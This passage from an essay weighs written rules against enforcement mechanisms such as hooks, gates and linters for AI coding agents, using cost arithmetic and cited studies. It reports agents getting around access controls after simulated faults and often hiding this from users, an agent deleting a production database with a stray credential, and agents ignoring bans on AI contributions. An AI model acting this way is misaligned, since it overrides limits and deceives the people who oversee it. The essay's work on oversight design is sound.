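**Nobody knows p for rare errors.** With the figures above, the restricted credential covers its monthly costs if the agent would otherwise delete production data in more than one use in 250,000. By the rule of three, an operator would need about 750,000 clean trials to show that the true rate is lower. It makes more sense to ask whether anyone could honestly claim that the agent's error rate is below the break-even rate.

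A compliance rate for agents in general doesn't help much either, because compliance differs so much between rules. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, compared the instructions in real context files with 6,541 commits that agents made under them. They had a language model turn each checkable instruction into a script, and found at least one relevant commit for 2,053 instructions. Agents always followed 54.4% of these instructions, never followed 37.3%, and sometimes followed the remaining 8.3%.

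Small samples explain some of this split. The median instruction had three relevant commits, and an instruction with only one can only score 0% or 100%. But among the 819 instructions with at least five relevant commits, 86.2% still scored 0% or 100%.

Voria and colleagues checked 94 of the scripts by hand and found that only 67 (71.3%) correctly tested the instruction. The most common fault was to treat an example in the context file, such as a particular filename, as a requirement. Such a script can score an instruction at 0% even when agents follow it, so the 37.3% may be too high. Many scripts also pass commits that have nothing to do with the instruction, so the researchers call their non-compliance figures a minimum. Nobody has measured which of these opposing errors is larger.

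The mean compliance rate was 59.8%, but few individual rules had a rate near it. An operator who used the mean for every rule would build mechanisms for rules that agents always follow and underestimate the need for others. Operators therefore have to estimate p separately for each rule.

Even for one rule, p can change with the circumstances. Baracaldo cites an experiment in which agents met simulated faults, such as a missing file. The agents took dangerous actions, such as getting around access controls, in 64.7% of the runs that encountered a fault. In more than half of the dangerous failures, the agent never reported the unsafe behaviour to the user. Tests without faults would miss most of this risk, and so would counting only the failures that agents report.

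**Some losses can't be undone.** In the sum, a 2% chance of losing $500,000 counts the same as a certain loss of $10,000. A large company may be able to accept that, but a start-up with $200,000 in the bank would go bankrupt the first time. In the invented case, the chance of at least one deletion within a year is 1 − 0.9999²⁴⁰⁰, or about 21%. The start-up should base its decision on that 21%, not on the monthly average. The average is also a poor guide when the loss falls on somebody else, such as a patient, who gets nothing from the operator's savings in other months.

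**Several agents may repeat one error.** Coding agents pick up faults from the code around them. In *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo (2026) reports that Codex agents copied existing patterns, even poor ones, while writing all of the roughly one million lines of code in an OpenAI product. If agents copy a bad pattern into four more places before anyone notices it, one breach leads to five repairs, so L is five times what it seemed. Agents that share a model and a rule may also make the same mistake independently on the same day, for example because they all read the same outdated document. The average number of breaches may be no higher, but nobody can learn from the first one before the others happen.

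### Enforce whatever must never happen

People who build and study agents disagree about when to move from a rule to a mechanism. In its June 2026 guidance, Anthropic recommends hooks and permissions for anything that must never happen, because Claude usually follows a written prohibition but can fail to do so under pressure, in a long or ambiguous session, or after reading a malicious instruction in a file. It also recommends a hook for anything that must happen every time, such as running a formatter after each edit.

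The evidence supports this for severe harms. The agents Yang, He and Zhou tested rarely refused to contribute to projects that banned AI contributions, even when shown the ban. The credential case also shows that a mechanism can be worthwhile even when the breach rate is too low to measure.

It can be difficult to decide what "must never happen" includes, because a team can write nearly any preference as a prohibition. For example, "Prefer const over let" becomes "Never use let". If the word "never" is enough to justify a mechanism, the operator soon has dozens of gates, each of which needs upkeep and wrongly blocks some actions. The harm a breach would cause is a better test, because it doesn't depend on how the rule is phrased.

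Baracaldo goes further and prefers fixed code wherever a requirement is concrete, but doesn't account for the harm a wrong check can do. The airline's baggage policy is concrete, yet the gate built from it was wrong nearly every time it refused a call. Even where a mechanism is possible, the calculation is still needed to show whether it is worthwhile.

### Start with a rule and enforce after repeated failure

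Lopopolo describes a more gradual approach: "When documentation falls short, we promote the rule into code." His team of three engineers, later seven, wrote none of the code themselves. They first put all their guidance into one large AGENTS.md file, but it crowded out the task, went out of date and was hard to check. They replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to other documents.

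The team then turned recurring complaints from code reviews into checks. Custom linters enforce naming conventions, limits on file size and the order in which parts of the program may depend on one another. The team left other choices open, so the agents must validate data where it enters the program, for example, but may use any software library to do so. *Agent Harness Engineering* recommends a similar habit of turning every mistake into a rule, which it calls a ratchet.

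Starting with a rule has a clear advantage when breaches do little harm. The results of Voria and colleagues suggest that agents follow about half of all checkable instructions without further help, so an operator who built a mechanism for each one would waste much of the effort. Rules that agents never follow are also easy to identify, because the first few relevant commits will break them.

"Repeated failure" needs a numerical threshold, which can be calculated from the costs. Over a year, the hypothetical formatter costs $100 to build and $60 to maintain. If each breach costs $0.50, the formatter saves money within the year only if it prevents more than 320 breaches, or about 27 a month. Three badly formatted files are too few to justify replacing the rule.

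This approach is dangerous when the first failure is a disaster. With the invented credential, the operator would learn that a rule wasn't enough only after the first deletion, which would happen after four years on average and cost $500,000. The approach also relies on somebody noticing the failures. Silent violations raise no error, so an operator who waited for complaints could conclude that the rule was working.

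An operator can avoid both problems by learning from failures that did no harm or happened to somebody else. A gate in record-only mode can count attempted breaches, as long as somebody checks the log before a serious one goes through. Other companies can learn from the deletion of PocketOS's database that an agent may use a credential it finds in an unrelated file.

Lopopolo describes the experience of one team, at a company that sells the agent the team used. He estimates that the product took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand, but no second team built it by hand for comparison. He also writes that nobody yet knows how coherent code built this way will remain over several years.

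### Trust better models and keep the harness thin

Some developers argue that most of the harness will become unnecessary. *Latent.Space's Is Harness Engineering real? (2026)* quotes Boris Cherny, who works on Claude Code, calling it "the thinnest possible wrapper over the model". It also quotes OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who recalls that before reasoning models existed, engineers built elaborate systems that called simpler models many times to get something like reasoning. Reasoning models then did the same job without those systems, and adding them often made the results worse. Brown expects models to replace much of today's scaffolding in the same way.

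Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), written by Lance Martin, supports this view with scores from BrowseComp, a benchmark that tests how well agents find information on the web. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 45.3% when the harness passed every tool result back to it, and 61.6% when it could write code to filter the results first. With the same setup for summarising long sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 43%, Opus 4.5 scored 68% and Opus 4.6 scored 84%. The post advises developers to keep asking what their harness can stop doing.

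Other comparisons give conflicting results on how much the harness matters. According to *Agent Harness Engineering*, one team moved a coding agent from the top 30 to the top 5 of a benchmark by changing only the harness. Latent.Space reports that METR found no advantage for Claude Code or Codex over a basic harness. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found little difference in success between harnesses running the same model. But each harness had a typical way of failing, such as sitting idle until time ran out, which recurred with both models in the study. Latent.Space also points out that companies selling models tend to favour thin harnesses, while those selling harnesses tend to disagree.

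All of these results measure how many tasks an agent completes, not how often it does something forbidden. Better models don't prevent forbidden actions as well as they would need to for the thin-harness view to be right. GPT-5.2 still attempted forbidden calls at the simulated airline, Claude Opus 5 still broke the marker rule, and the more capable model in McMillan's study complied less often.

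A better model lowers p, which removes the case for some mechanisms long before others. The invented formatter stops covering its upkeep once the breach rate falls tenfold, from 5% to 0.5%. The credential stops covering its monthly costs only after a 25-fold improvement, to one use in 250,000. But operators tend to give better models more work and more authority, which raises N and L. If a company lets its agent make ten times as many changes to production because it makes a tenth as many mistakes per change, the expected loss stays the same.

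The two sides disagree less about safety than their slogans suggest. Martin's post also recommends keeping boundaries around actions that are hard to reverse, and explains how to make them easier to enforce. When an agent acts by running shell commands, the harness receives only a line of text and has to work out what the command will do. If the developer gives a risky action its own tool, the harness receives a named action with separate arguments, which it can check, log or show to a user for confirmation.

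The thin-harness position is therefore sound for the parts of a harness that help the model do better work, but not for the parts that limit damage.

### Why a rule and a mechanism together often beat either

Reddy and colleagues and Palumbo and colleagues measured gains at the simulated airline from adding a mechanism to a written policy. Neither team ran the mechanism without the policy, so we don't know how much the policy contributed, but there are good reasons to think that it matters.

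An agent that relies only on a gate learns that an action is forbidden after trying it. An agent that knows the policy can plan a permitted solution from the start, without losing time on refused calls. It can also explain the decision to the customer instead of first promising something the airline won't allow.

The rule also limits the damage when the mechanism breaks. Suppose 100 customers a day ask the airline for forbidden cancellations, and the gate crashes and lets every call through for a day. An agent that follows the written policy 95% of the time will make about 5 wrong cancellations, while one that has never seen the policy may make all 100.

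The mechanism, in turn, can deliver the rule when it is most useful, in the message that comes with a refusal. Lopopolo's team includes instructions for fixing the problem in its linters' error messages. In the ActPlane experiment by Zheng and colleagues, such explanations more than tripled the number of violation cases that ended in compliance. An operator can put the details of a rarely needed rule in such a message, so that they take up no space in the agent's context until it needs them.

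Finally, the rule can cover what the mechanism can't check. For example, a gate can require that 80% of the code has tests, while the context file includes a rule that tests must fail if the code is wrong.

Using both a rule and a mechanism isn't always better. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files (2026)* lists as a common mistake rules in AGENTS.md that repeat what a linter or formatter already checks. It draws partly on articles by practitioners, who argue that such rules add little and distract the agent from more important ones. McMillan's results on file length give some reason to doubt that they distract the agent, but the repeated rules still cost money, and someone has to keep them consistent with the linter.

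The rule is worth keeping if knowing about it would change what the agent does. A formatter corrects the layout whatever the agent writes, so a rule about indentation changes nothing. If the agent's credentials don't let it delete production data, it has to find another plan, so it helps to tell the agent in advance that such deletions are off limits and whom to ask.

### When to do neither

Some errors do so little harm and are so easy to reverse that neither a rule nor a mechanism is worth the trouble. Lopopolo's team lets its agents add changes to the product with few blocking checks. When a test fails unpredictably, the team often runs it again later instead of holding up the change. He says agents produce changes much faster than people can attend to them, so "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". In the sum, L is small and B is large. He adds that the same policy would be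 irresponsible for a team that makes few changes.

Even errors that are easy to fix add up. Lopopolo's team of three to seven engineers used to spend every Friday cleaning up poor code from its agents, a total of three to seven person-days a week. The team then wrote down its principles and set background agents to look for deviations and propose corrections. A person can review most of these corrections in less than a minute. The team lets the errors happen and fixes them soon afterwards, before other agents can copy them.

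A written rule has a cost too, because the harness sends it to the model with every call. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a rule is 30 tokens long and a company runs 10,000 sessions a month with 50 calls each. The rule adds 15 million tokens a month, which cost $45 at $3 per million. Anthropic charges a tenth of the price for the unchanging part of the input if it is cached (stored for reuse), so the rule might cost only $4.50. But if it prevents five errors a month at $0.50 each, it saves only $2.50, and the company would do better to delete the rule and fix the errors.

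### A checklist

An operator can take the steps in this order, stopping as soon as one of them settles the matter.

1. **Price one breach.** Estimate the usual loss and the worst plausible one, who would bear it, and whether anyone could undo it.
2. **If a single breach would be unacceptable, act before the first one.** Withhold the capability or credential if the agent's job doesn't need it. Otherwise put a gate at the service that carries out the action, or add a delay that makes the action reversible. If no program can recognise a breach, have a person approve the action, or don't give the agent the task.
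3. **If a breach is cheap and easily reversed, do neither.** Correct the errors as they appear, but keep a count of them, so that someone notices if the total becomes expensive.
4. **For anything in between, write a rule.** Put it where the harness always loads it, and measure how often agents break it on long, realistic tasks. Run the same tasks without the rule, and delete it if it makes no difference.
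5. **If agents break the rule too often, find out why.** A missing fact or a lost instruction may need only a change to the agent's input.
6. **If the breaches continue, ask whether a program could detect them** from the proposed action and the records it can read. If it couldn't, review a sample of the agent's work, or have a second model review it if the sum allows.
7. **Do the sum over a fixed period, such as a year.** Repeat it with a breach rate ten times higher and ten times lower. If the answer changes, collect more data before building anything expensive.
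8. **Run the mechanism in record-only mode,** using old logs if real breaches would be too costly, and compare its precision with B / (L + B). Turn on blocking only if the precision is higher.
9. **Return a reason and a permitted next step with every refusal.** Keep the written rule if it helps the agent to plan, and delete it if the mechanism does the work unaided.
10. **Do the sum again whenever the model, the tools or the requirement changes,** and remove the mechanism if it no longer pays.
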